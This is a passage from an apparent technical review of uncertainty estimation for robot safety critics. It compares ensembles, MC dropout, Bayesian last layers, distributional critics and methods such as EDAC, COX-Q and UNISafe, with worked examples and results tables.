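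It is unclear whether greater width alone necessarily eliminates disagreement between ensemble members. Kirsch argues that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, whatever their starting weights. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' formula, however, some disagreement remains at infinite width because each network retains part of its random starting function on inputs away from the data.

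Their experiment on the line with a gap in the data is more informative for critics. They increased the network width from 32 to 32,768 units and scaled the weights in two ways. Under the scaling that the theory assumes, the critics' disagreement became very small and lost its useful pattern. Under a scaling that lets wide networks keep learning new features, even the widest critics disagreed in the right places. The team's explanation is a hypothesis, and the widest ensembles had four members under the first scaling. Still, the result suggests that engineers can make critics larger and keep the useful disagreement if they choose the scaling carefully.

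### What disagreement adds to one network

A single network's probability already expresses some uncertainty, so an ensemble is worth its cost as an alarm only if disagreement adds something. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with image classifiers. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which splits into two parts:

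uncertainty of the average = variance between networks + average uncertainty of one network

For example, if two networks give a yes/no event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, their average prediction is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 0.5. Each network's own uncertainty is 0.42, and the variance between their predictions, summed over both outcomes, adds the remaining 0.08.

As in earlier studies, the networks disagreed more on OOD images, but each network was also individually less certain about them. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and OOD images for which the individual networks were equally uncertain. The variance between networks was almost the same for both kinds of image in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

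If this result holds for safety critics, it is a serious problem, because an alarm is most needed when every critic confidently predicts low risk in an unfamiliar situation. The critics would disagree there about as little as in a familiar situation with the same low estimates. The problem comes from the ensembles, since exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem did give higher variance on OOD inputs after the same adjustment.

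However, the OOD images differed fairly mildly from the training images. They showed the same kinds of object but came from other collections or had added blur or fog. A new kind of hazard can be a much larger change. When Hoel and colleagues' simulated truck met an oncoming vehicle, disagreement rose from about 0.01 to more than 0.2. This was one chosen situation with no comparable adjustment, so it doesn't refute the finding, but it shows that disagreement can rise sharply when the inputs change enough.

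Abe and colleagues also tested what disagreement measures, if not unfamiliarity, by comparing an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of similar overall performance. Both outperformed a single small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on OOD ones. Disagreement therefore partly identifies cases that a small network handles badly and a larger one would handle better. Like Jain and Bates's results, this complicates using disagreement to measure missing data.

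### Making the critics differ

With five critics, the spread matches the typical error of the mean only if the correlation is as low as 0.44. An engineer can lower the correlation by reducing the common error or by increasing the private ones, and most remedies do the latter. Suppose s is 1 and r is 0.9, and a remedy raises the private variance from 0.1 to 1.125. The spread and the error of the mean are then both 1.06, so the spread is a fair estimate of the error. But the remedy has also raised the error of the mean from 0.96 to 1.06 and each critic's own error from 1 to 1.42. It is worthwhile only if the private errors grow in unfamiliar situations and stay small in familiar ones.

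**Randomised prior functions** are designed to have this effect, because training cancels each member's fixed random function at the training examples but not elsewhere. How well they work depends on their scale. In the earlier example with no data about ice, the members' ice weights had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ice actually adds 3 to the logit of failure, the common part of the squared error is 9 and the private part is 1, so 90% of the squared error is common to all members. A prior with a standard deviation of about 3.4 would make the spread match the error of a five-critic ensemble, but the engineer would have to choose that value without knowing how dangerous ice is.

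Osband and colleagues tested prior functions on reward critics, and so did Hoel and colleagues, although collisions counted in their reward.

Resampling has a smaller effect. In Jain and Bates's tasks, it added 0.21 to 0.55 times as much uncertainty as random training choices. If the same ratios applied here, the spread of five critics with a private variance of 0.1 would rise from 0.32 to between 0.35 and 0.39. Kahn and colleagues used resampling for their collision predictors, but their main comparison did not isolate its effect.

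An and colleagues proposed a more direct method for reward critics in 2021, called EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic). Chenreddy and Delage describe it as a way to avoid the large ensembles that SAC-N needs. EDAC considers the slope of each critic's estimate, which shows how the estimate changes as the action changes. Training penalises the cosine similarity between the slopes of different critics,

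gᵢ·gⱼ / (|gᵢ||gⱼ|)

where gᵢ is the slope of critic i. Two critics can give the same estimate for a recorded action and still differ for a slightly different one if their slopes differ. For slopes of length 1 and cosine similarity c, the difference between the slopes has length √(2 − 2c). This is 0.14 for c = 0.99 and 1.41 for c = 0, so in the direction where the critics differ most, they move apart ten times as fast.

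Where the data include many similar actions, the data largely determine the slope and a modest penalty can't change it much, so disagreement should grow mainly around actions with few similar ones in the data. Chenreddy and Delage report that EDAC's penalty improved uncertainty estimates and made learning more reliable. But the penalty applies to recorded states, so it has no direct effect in states unlike any in the data. It probably wouldn't help with Lütjens and colleagues' familiar-looking pedestrians either.

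Other penalties encourage disagreement between the predictions themselves. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) tested such penalties on nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers. The penalties improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging disagreement was often harmless for large networks. This is because large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so they can disagree there only if some of them become less accurate.

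A safety critic is likely to face the same difficulty, since most recorded steps are safe. If five critics correctly give a step a risk near 0, they can be made to disagree only if some overestimate the risk, which would cause false alarms in familiar situations. However, the study judged ensembles by the quality of their predictions. An engineer who wants an alarm might accept somewhat worse predictions to get better warnings, but the study does not settle whether making the critics disagree more would improve the warnings.

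Using different architectures avoids this problem, because each network can still train to be as accurate as possible. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 classifiers and found that mixing architectures helped slightly, but much less than using stronger networks. In their 2022 study, mixed ensembles and MC dropout were no more accurate on OOD images than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar images. All these networks learned from the same images, so they could still share errors caused by the data. Giving a robot's critics different sensors may be more useful. If every camera-based critic missed a glass door, a critic with a depth sensor that detected the door would disagree with them.

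### Measuring the correlation

These experiments used reward critics or image classifiers, so their numbers may not apply to safety critics. To measure how correlated the members' errors are in a particular safety critic ensemble, an engineer can leave one kind of failure, such as rollovers, out of the training data, then compare the members' errors when they estimate risk in situations that lead to rollovers.

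The comparison requires the true risk of each situation, because errors measured against a single outcome look more similar than they are. Suppose the true risk is 0.3 and each critic's squared error is 0.04 on average, half of it shared, so the true correlation between errors is 0.5. If the engineer scores the critics against single outcomes of 0 or 1, chance adds a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to every critic's error, all of it shared because the outcome is the same for all of them. The shared part is then 0.23 out of 0.25, an apparent correlation of 0.92. In a simulator, the engineer can instead repeat each situation 1,000 times and score the critics against the observed failure rate. This reduces the added variance to 0.0002 and brings the measured correlation back to about 0.5.

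The test situations should come from the policy the robot will use, because that policy tends to reach situations where the critics make the same errors. The engineer should also repeat the test with other kinds of failure, because critics that make independent errors about rollovers may still all miss a glass door.

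## Does uncertainty rise away from the training data?

An uncertainty estimate can warn of unfamiliar inputs only if it is low where there is plenty of data and high where there is none. An ensemble can fail this test because its members make the same errors. It can also fail because a method's design can determine where its uncertainty is high, almost regardless of where the data are.

### Dropout and the amount of data

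Consider a network with one weight w and one input x. Dropout keeps the weight with probability p, and divides the output by p when it does so that the average stays at wx. The variance of the output is then

w²x² · (1 − p)/p

With w = 2, x = 1 and p = 0.8, the output is 2.5 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 1. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and it doesn't have to change w either. If every example has x = 1 and a target of 2.5, the weight that minimises the average squared error under dropout is 2, whether there are ten examples or ten million. A Bayesian model with prior and noise variances of 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.30 after ten examples and 0.0003 after ten million.

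Osband and colleagues (2018) prove more generally that, for any network and any loss, copying the whole dataset many times does not change the distribution of dropout's outputs. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, but a robot that repeats the same manoeuvre all day produces similarly repetitive data.

Under Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the dropout spread still doesn't shrink as training examples are added. For a fixed noise level, their formula requires weight decay to weaken in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. If the decay holds the weight w at 1.67 with ten examples, the weaker decay at 100 examples lets w reach 1.96, so the spread grows slightly, from 0.83 to 0.98.

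A larger network can reduce the spread through redundancy. If 100 units share the weight of 2 equally and drop out independently, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1. Training encourages this sharing because the variance from dropout adds to the loss. But the spread then depends on the network's width and the length of training as well as on the data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) illustrates this on one small dataset, where the regions that dropout estimated as uncertain changed greatly with the dropout rate, the number of training passes and the architecture.

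Experiments differ on how often dropout's uncertainty fails to respond to more training data. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) found that the amount of data did not affect the uncertainty, so the engineer had to adjust the dropout rate to get a sensible value. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that both dropout and ensembles became more certain with more data on handwritten digits, but neither followed a consistent trend on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Large networks trained on few examples had low uncertainty when it should have been highest. A large safety critic also has few examples at the start of a robot's training.

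One remedy is to learn the dropout rate during training. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) tested this on noisy points from a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rate fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. In the one-weight example, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the spread, while the same growth in data would cut the Bayesian model's standard deviation about 30-fold. Redundancy can make up some of the difference, but Osband and colleagues point out that the method has no guarantee on how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference. The experiment also does not show what happens on unfamiliar inputs, because the test points came from the same distribution as the training data.

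### Gaps in the data

In the one-weight example, the standard deviation is always half the size of the output. If the output is a critic's logit, adding one standard deviation turns −8 into −4 and −2 into −1, and adding two turns every negative logit into 0, which is a 50% risk. The penalty depends only on the prediction, so it can't separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* describes the same scaling in full networks, especially when dropout comes just before the last linear layer, and suggests using dropout only in the inner layers.

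Dropout can also miss a gap between two well-covered regions. Suppose a drone's training flights used only slow or fast rotor speeds, and its frame resonates dangerously at a speed in between. Take a network with a single layer of ReLU units and dropout on their outputs. If hᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢ its outgoing weight, the variance is

(1 − p)/p · Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

Each hᵢ is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its square curves upward, and so does the sum. A curve of this shape can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. If the variance is 0.01 at the slow and the fast speeds, it is at most 0.01 at every speed between them.

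Foong and colleagues (2019) prove that, in some simple situations, dropout in a network with one hidden layer cannot both fit two separate clusters of data confidently and become more uncertain between them. The same applies to a Gaussian distribution over the weights that treats each weight as independent. The proof does not cover deeper networks.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout in a network with two hidden layers. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, with none in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process (GP) and a full Bayesian network both became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's spread stayed roughly constant throughout. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole but its uncertainty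 did not rise there, even though it had 10,000 training points and the GP had only 500.

When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did widen in the gap in the training data. Lütjens and colleagues combined five dropout networks, so differences between those networks may also have produced much of the rise in variance they saw on corrupted observations. Djupskås and colleagues tested only small regression problems and say that rejecting dropout altogether would take more experiments.

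### ReLU networks far from the data

A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the same units are active, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that activate the same units form a convex region. There are finitely many of these regions, so an input that moves outwards from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit changes at a constant rate with distance, and unless that rate is zero, the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

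In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that ReLU classifiers become highly confident as inputs move far from the training data in almost every direction. The proof assumes that no two class scores have the same slope in the network's outer linear regions, which they consider a very weak condition.

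Suppose an ensemble has three members whose logits in some direction are −1, −2 and −3 times the distance.

| Distance | Spread of probabilities | Spread of logits | Risk at mean plus one spread | Risk at mean plus three spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 4.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 10 | 0.005% | over 99.99% |

Lütjens and colleagues measured spread on the probability scale, but an alarm based on that spread becomes less likely to go off as the input moves away from the data. The spread of the logits rises, as it should, but adding it once to the mean logit still makes distant actions look almost perfectly safe. Adding k spreads gives a cautious logit of (k − 2) times the distance, so the filter eventually allows everything in this direction if k is below 2 and blocks everything if k is above 2. With slopes of −4, −5 and −6, the threshold for k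 would be 5, so an engineer can't choose k in advance without knowing how the members will extrapolate.

The ensemble does much better if its members extrapolate in opposite directions. With slopes of −1, −2 and 3, the probabilities at distance 10 are close to 0, 0 and 1, and their spread is 0.58. The dangerous directions are those in which every member's estimated risk falls.

Hein and colleagues also show that temperature scaling doesn't help. This common correction divides the logits by a constant chosen on familiar data, but after dividing by 10, the same overconfidence still appears ten times further out. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, but a critic may receive a speed or a force far beyond the range in its training data. Clipping such inputs to the training range would prevent extreme logits, but the critic would then treat a car at 55 m/s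 like the fastest car in its data.

By contrast, the outputs of a network built from radial basis functions fade to zero far from the training data, because they are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. With typical settings (a width parameter of 1 and a total weight of 10), Hein and colleagues' formula implies that a yes/no network of this kind gives a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 for every input at least 2.5 units from the nearest example. A safety filter with a 10% limit would therefore block all inputs that far from the training data.

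One proposed method for ReLU networks adds noise images to the training data, with low confidence as the target. It also searches near each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there. This reduced confidence on noise and on some unrelated real images. An engineer could train a critic the same way, but would have to choose noise that resembles the unfamiliar situations the robot will meet.

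### A Gaussian over the weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights of a yes/no classifier with a Gaussian distribution. If m is the mean logit and v its variance, the standard approximation for the average probability is

L(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where L is the logistic function. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and √v does too, so their ratio approaches a constant and the probability stops short of 0 or 1. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough for this, which supports the use of Bayesian heads.

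If the slope in the earlier example has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimated risk is 16% at distance 1, 5.6% at distance 3 and 4.1% at distance 10, and never falls below about 4%. This is a large improvement on 0.005%, but a filter with a 10% limit still allows the action. The slope's standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 to keep the estimated risk above 10% at every distance. The estimate also still falls with distance, so the critic gives the most unfamiliar inputs the lowest risk estimates.

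The remaining 4% comes from the tail of the Gaussian. About 2.3% of the possible slopes are positive, and far from the data these predict certain failure while the rest predict none. The exact limit is therefore 2.3%, so the approximation happens to overestimate the risk. If the engineer draws 20 sets of weights instead of using the formula, there is a 63% chance that none has a positive slope, in which case the estimated risk far from the data is close to zero.

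The proven bound can be much looser than this example suggests. It depends on the weights' smallest variance in any direction, which data reduce. If the mean weight vector has length 2 and the smallest variance is 0.01, about what remained after 100 identical examples in the earlier Bayesian-head example, the bound guarantees only that the risk stays above about 10⁻¹⁴.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested a last-layer Laplace approximation and deep kernel learning on real images and on noise images with pixel values 2,000 times too large. The table shows the AUROC for detecting OOD images by low confidence. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

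| Training images | OOD images | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extreme noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| CIFAR-100 | Extreme noise | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Handwritten digits | Extreme noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.997 |

The Bayesian last layer usually improved detection of extreme noise from complete failure to near-perfect, but it hardly changed the results on real images. Deep kernels detected the noise well but did worse than an ordinary network at telling house numbers from CIFAR-100. So a method that works well on inputs far from the training data does not necessarily detect unfamiliar images closer to it.

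In the digit experiment, the network with a Bayesian last layer was 99.9% confident about the noise. The proof covers only binary classifiers, and the method worked when the network had just two digits to distinguish. Kristiadi and colleagues also chose the prior variance using uniform noise as example out-of-distribution data, which makes success on scaled-up noise less surprising.

The choice of prior variance can also lower confidence on familiar inputs. In the two-digit task, average confidence on ordinary test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The method doesn't move the point where the probability is 50%, so the classifier still gives the same answers. But a safety filter usually has a threshold much lower than 50%. A critic with similar confidence would estimate the risk of familiar safe actions at about 20% on average, and a filter with a 10% limit would block many of them.

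### Reinforcement learning agents and pure noise

In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues tested both requirements on reinforcement learning agents. They added dropout, ensembles, deep kernels or posterior networks (which estimate how much nearby data there is) to deep Q-networks. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They used five random seeds per method, 80 networks per ensemble and 80 samples per dropout estimate. For the OOD test, they replaced the observed state with Gaussian noise at every step and measured how well the uncertainty separated these states from ordinary ones.

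Deep kernels and posterior networks detected the noise very well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. Varying the ensemble from 10 to 80 networks made little difference on CartPole. The posterior network's uncertainty fell during training, while uncertainty for the other three methods rose or did not settle.

The success of the two distance-aware methods has a theoretical explanation. As an input moves outwards along a ray, a ReLU encoder's features usually also move away in a straight line. This makes an ordinary output layer overconfident, but it also moves the features further from a deep kernel's reference points, so the variance returns to its prior value. In a posterior network, the estimated density falls towards zero, with the same effect. The proof as stated requires the encoder's features to have linearly independent slopes, which is impossible for the deep kernel's 64 features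 when a state has only 4 to 8 numbers. However, the argument still holds if the features keep changing along the ray.

The ensemble results are harder to interpret. These ensembles had no randomised prior functions. Charpentier and colleagues cite the 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues for the claim that the uncertainty of dropout and ensembles may not converge, but that paper's lemma covers only dropout. Osband and colleagues state that ensembles with prior functions become more certain as data accumulate, and prove it for linear models with Gaussian noise.

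The scale of the predictions may also have affected the trend. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. With the discount factor of 0.99, an episode of ten steps is worth about 10 and one of 200 steps about 87. If the networks always disagree by 5%, the spread of their predictions grows from about 0.5 to 4.3 as the agent improves. High disagreement about familiar states would also make the noise harder to detect. Scale would affect a safety critic less, because its output can't exceed 1.

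Some of the researchers had developed posterior networks, so an independent test would be useful. The noise is also an unrealistic hazard. CartPole ends an episode when the pole leans more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and about 79% of angles drawn from the noise exceed this limit. A simple range check on the angle would have caught those states. Missing such noise is therefore a bad sign for dropout and plain ensembles, but a method's success at detecting it is only weak evidence that the method would flag a real hazard.

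Charpentier and colleagues also tested milder changes of increasing strength. Deep kernels and posterior networks became more uncertain under most of these changes, especially when noise affected the observed states. Changes to the actions, such as the motor pushing harder or more weakly than the agent had commanded, were the most difficult. None of the four methods has a guarantee for this case, because the change affects what an action does and may leave the critic's inputs similar to the training data.

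### Gradual shifts

Ensembles look much better in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, where Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the calibration of classifiers as inputs moved gradually away from the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. For a task that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categories in the input with random ones. The table gives the expected calibration error that each method stayed below in three quarters of the shifted conditions.

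| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |
| MC dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | 0.275 | 0.148 | 0.162 |

Ensembles were clearly the best on photographs, and most of the gain came from the first five networks. On the advertisements, dropout was better calibrated, and the ensemble was slightly worse than a single network. The advertisement task is closer to what many safety critics do, because it predicts a yes/no outcome from a list of numbers and categories. The Bayesian last layer helped little on photographs, but Ovadia and colleagues fitted it with a different approximation than Kristiadi and colleagues did.

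Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not predict good calibration on shifted data. In a harder test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other classes at testing. The ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

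Ensembles did well on distorted photographs but poorly on noise in the control tasks. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Ovadia and colleagues scored the averaged probability, which includes each network's own uncertainty. Blurring a photograph often raises that uncertainty, because the object is still familiar but there is less evidence for any one class. Charpentier and colleagues used only the variance between networks, and networks given a state of pure noise need not predict a value near the middle of the range. Their networks also learned from temporal-difference targets, which add further errors.

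An ensemble is therefore a reasonable choice for a robot that faces fading light or a slowly worsening sensor, if the engineer tests the ensemble's calibration under those conditions. Extreme inputs need a distance-aware model or a separate check on the range of each input. A range check takes little compute and doesn't depend on how a network extrapolates. But it would not catch the drone's missing rotor speeds, because they lie between two speeds in the training data.

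## Can missing knowledge be separated from chance?

Suppose a delivery drone can fly through either of two gaps between buildings. It has flown through the first 1,000 times and crashed 50 times because of gusts, so the risk there is about 5%. It has never flown through the second, but the drone's safety critic estimates a 5% risk there too. More flights through the first gap would hardly change the figure, so the engineer only has to decide whether 5% is acceptable. The sensible response to the second gap is to avoid it or gather data, perhaps with a slow test flight.

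An alarm that reacts to both kinds of uncertainty can't distinguish these two cases. Combining the two kinds also misdirects exploration. Charpentier and colleagues point out that a region can be uncertain just because a sensor is noisy there, and that an agent learns little by visiting it.

For a single flight, however, only the average risk matters. Suppose the 5% risk for the unknown gap comes from 20 equally plausible critics, of which 19 predict no crash and one predicts a certain crash. The chance of a crash on the next flight is 5%, as it is for the gusty gap. One safe flight through the unknown gap would rule out the critic that predicted a crash and reduce the estimated risk to zero, while one safe flight through the gusty gap would barely change the estimate.

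### Two ways to split uncertainty

Let Y be 1 if an action leads to failure and 0 if it does not. Let p be the failure probability given by a randomly chosen ensemble member, and m the average of p over all members. The variance of Y is m(1 − m), which is half of Abe and colleagues' uncertainty measure for a yes/no event, and it splits in the same way:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part, m − E[p²], is the members' average estimate of the variance due to chance (aleatoric). The second, E[p²] − m², is the disagreement between their predictions (epistemic). The two parts add up to m − m².

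The other common split uses entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + (H(m) − E[H(p)])

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits this approach to Depeweg and colleagues, explains why the first term represents chance. Fixing one model removes uncertainty about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction is due to chance. The formula averages this entropy over all the models because nobody knows which one is right.

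| Members' estimates | Variance: chance + ignorance | Entropy: chance + ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 | 1 + 0 bits |
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | 0.21 + 0.04 | 0.88 + 0.12 bits |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 + 0.25 | 0 + 1 bits |

The mean risk is 0.5 in every row, so an ordinary critic could not tell these states apart.

But the estimate of chance depends on how accurate the members' probabilities are. Suppose the true risk in the last row is 0.5. The formula gives a chance part of 0, because every member predicts a probability of either 0 or 1. With enough data, all the members would move to 0.5 and the chance part would rise to its maximum of 0.25, even though the environment had not changed.

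### Critics that predict the spread of outcomes

For a yes/no outcome, the probability p determines the spread. Costs and rewards can take many values, so a critic that predicts only their average doesn't show how much they vary. Distributional critics, like those in RACER, predict the whole distribution, often as a set of quantiles. The 10% quantile is the value that the outcome falls below 10% of the time. The training loss for this quantile weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate, so the prediction settles where overestimates are one-ninth as common as underestimates. The temporal-difference target combines the observed reward with the next state's predicted quantiles instead of only its predicted average.

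One distributional critic cannot separate ignorance from chance. Kanazawa and colleagues note that its predicted spread can contain both kinds of uncertainty early in training but mainly reflects chance afterwards. To separate the two, Hoel, Wolff and Laine train ten such critics in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), each with a randomised prior function and its own targets. They estimate chance by averaging the critics' values for each quantile and taking the variance across quantiles. They estimate ignorance by averaging each critic's quantiles and taking the variance across critics.

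Suppose two critics both predict a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability. The chance part is then 100 and the ignorance part is 0. If one critic instead predicts +10 for certain and the other −10 for certain, the chance part is 0 and the ignorance part is 100. The ignorance part compares only the critics' averages, so it can be zero even when they disagree about risk. For example, if one critic predicts 0 for certain and the other predicts +10 or −10 with equal probability, both averages are 0 and so is the estimated ignorance, although the critics disagree about whether the reward is uncertain.

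### Two thresholds at an intersection

Hoel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated truck at an intersection where obstacles hide some of the crossing traffic. The reward is 10 for getting across and -10 for a collision, and the other vehicles don't brake for the truck.

In sparse traffic, an agent with one distributional critic, trained to maximise its average reward, drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of test episodes. In one example, the critic had assigned a small probability to a negative reward before the collision. Training the agent on the worst half of outcomes instead reduced collisions to 0.1% but raised the average crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

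In dense traffic, each of the two parts of the uncertainty has a limit on its standard deviation. If a decision exceeds either limit, the truck stops before the intersection, as long as it still can. Each row averages five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble quantile network, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
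| Chance limit of 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Chance limit of 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Chance limit of 1.5, ignorance limit of 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

With a chance limit of 1.5, a few collisions remain. Tightening that limit removes them but adds 24 seconds to each crossing, whereas adding a limit on ignorance removes them and adds less than 2 seconds. This is good evidence that a separate estimate of ignorance is useful. The evidence would be stronger if the study had also tested a single limit on the sum of the two variances, which is what an engineer would use if they couldn't separate them.

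The long crossing times may partly reflect harmless uncertainty. Rewards lose 5% of their value per second, so crossing after 5 seconds is worth 7.7 and crossing after 12 seconds is worth 5.4. If both are equally likely, the standard deviation is 1.2, above the strictest limit, even when the truck is certain not to collide. A limit on the predicted probability of collision would not be affected by this uncertainty.

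Hoel and colleagues tested uncertainty from missing knowledge separately by starting the truck near the intersection with a clear view and raising the other cars' top speed from 15 m/s, the highest in training, to 25 m/s. A strict enough limit on this uncertainty kept collisions from increasing with speed, but it also increased the number of episodes in which the truck never crossed. The result required enough networks and large enough prior functions.

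### Ignorance from pooled quantiles

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) use disagreement between critics to decide what to explore. Their algorithm, COX-Q, calculates the mean and standard deviation of each quantile across critics. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the reward quantiles and subtracts a multiple of it from the cost quantiles, so actions the critics disagree on look more attractive.

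COX-Q also limits how far this optimism can move an action. If the mean predicted cost is 8, the cost limit is 10, and cost rises by 4 per unit of movement, the action can move by at most 0.5.

Differences between critics at the same quantile suggest ignorance, because with unlimited data, well-trained critics would agree on every quantile, however random the environment is. Comparing quantiles also catches the disagreement that Hoel and colleagues' measure misses. If one critic predicts 0 for certain and the other predicts +10 or −10, both their lower and upper quantiles differ by 10.

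The weakness is that COX-Q pools the quantiles of all the critics into one shared training target. Suppose a familiar state always leads to an unfamiliar one, where one critic predicts a cost of 0 and another a cost of 10, both with certainty. The table shows what the two critics learn about the familiar state under three designs, assuming they fit their targets exactly and ignoring both discounting and an optional step in which COX-Q discards the lowest cost quantiles.

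| Training target | Predictions for the familiar state | Chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each critic's own (Hoel and colleagues) | One predicts 0, the other 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Pooled quantiles (Li and colleagues) | Both predict 0 or 10, equally likely | 25 | 0 |
| Averaged quantiles (Kanazawa and colleagues) | Both predict 5 for certain | 0 | 0 |

Pooling makes missing knowledge about the later state look like chance in the earlier one. As with the shared targets for ordinary critics, an alarm for missing knowledge would not go off in the familiar state. A cautious agent could still avoid that state because the predicted costs include 10.

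Li and colleagues say the major limitation of their study is the reliability of their epistemic estimate. They suspect that pooling makes the critics too similar on inputs that are nearly out-of-distribution, and suggest using randomised priors to fix this. Treating the spread among the critics as epistemic uncertainty is therefore reasonable in principle but doubtful with this training method.

The COX-Q experiments do not test the uncertainty estimate directly. At a simulated T-junction, COX-Q collided in 21 of 2,000 test episodes and had 1,794 unsafe events during training, compared with 28 collisions and 3,837 unsafe events for a rival exploration method. Both methods relied on pooled quantile critics, so the comparison mainly measures how well each one used its estimates. The researchers also trained each method only once on this task.

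### UNISafe: separating the two in a world model

UNISafe, a 2025 system by Seo and colleagues, separates missing knowledge from chance at each step, when it predicts the next state. Its world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers. A separate ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next list from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution whose variance represents chance.

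The uncertainty score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence. Like the entropy split, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, but it uses Rényi entropy, −log ∫p(z)²dz, which has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. For two networks that predict one number with the same noise σ and means Δ apart, the formula reduces to

−log[½(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²))]

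| Noise σ | Variance of the means, Δ = 1 | Divergence, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The same disagreement scores high where outcomes are predictable and close to zero where they are noisy.

UNISafe's filter treats any transition with an uncertainty score above a threshold as a failure, just as it treats toppling a block. It then uses the world model to calculate how close the robot would come to failure from each state if the robot acted as safely as possible. If every available action leads to a known failure or to high uncertainty, the filter counts the state as unsafe and replaces any action that leads there. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction on held-out familiar trajectories, which limits false alarms on familiar data but provides no guarantee about missed dangers.

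The first test used a simulated Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data contained 1,000 trajectories that never entered the forbidden areas. Seo and colleagues compared the learned filter with the exact answer on a grid of states, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter classifies correctly.

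| Uncertainty measure | Unsafe states classified as safe | Balanced accuracy | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| Variance of the means | 2.8% | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted noise | 11.9% | 0.83 | 79.0% |

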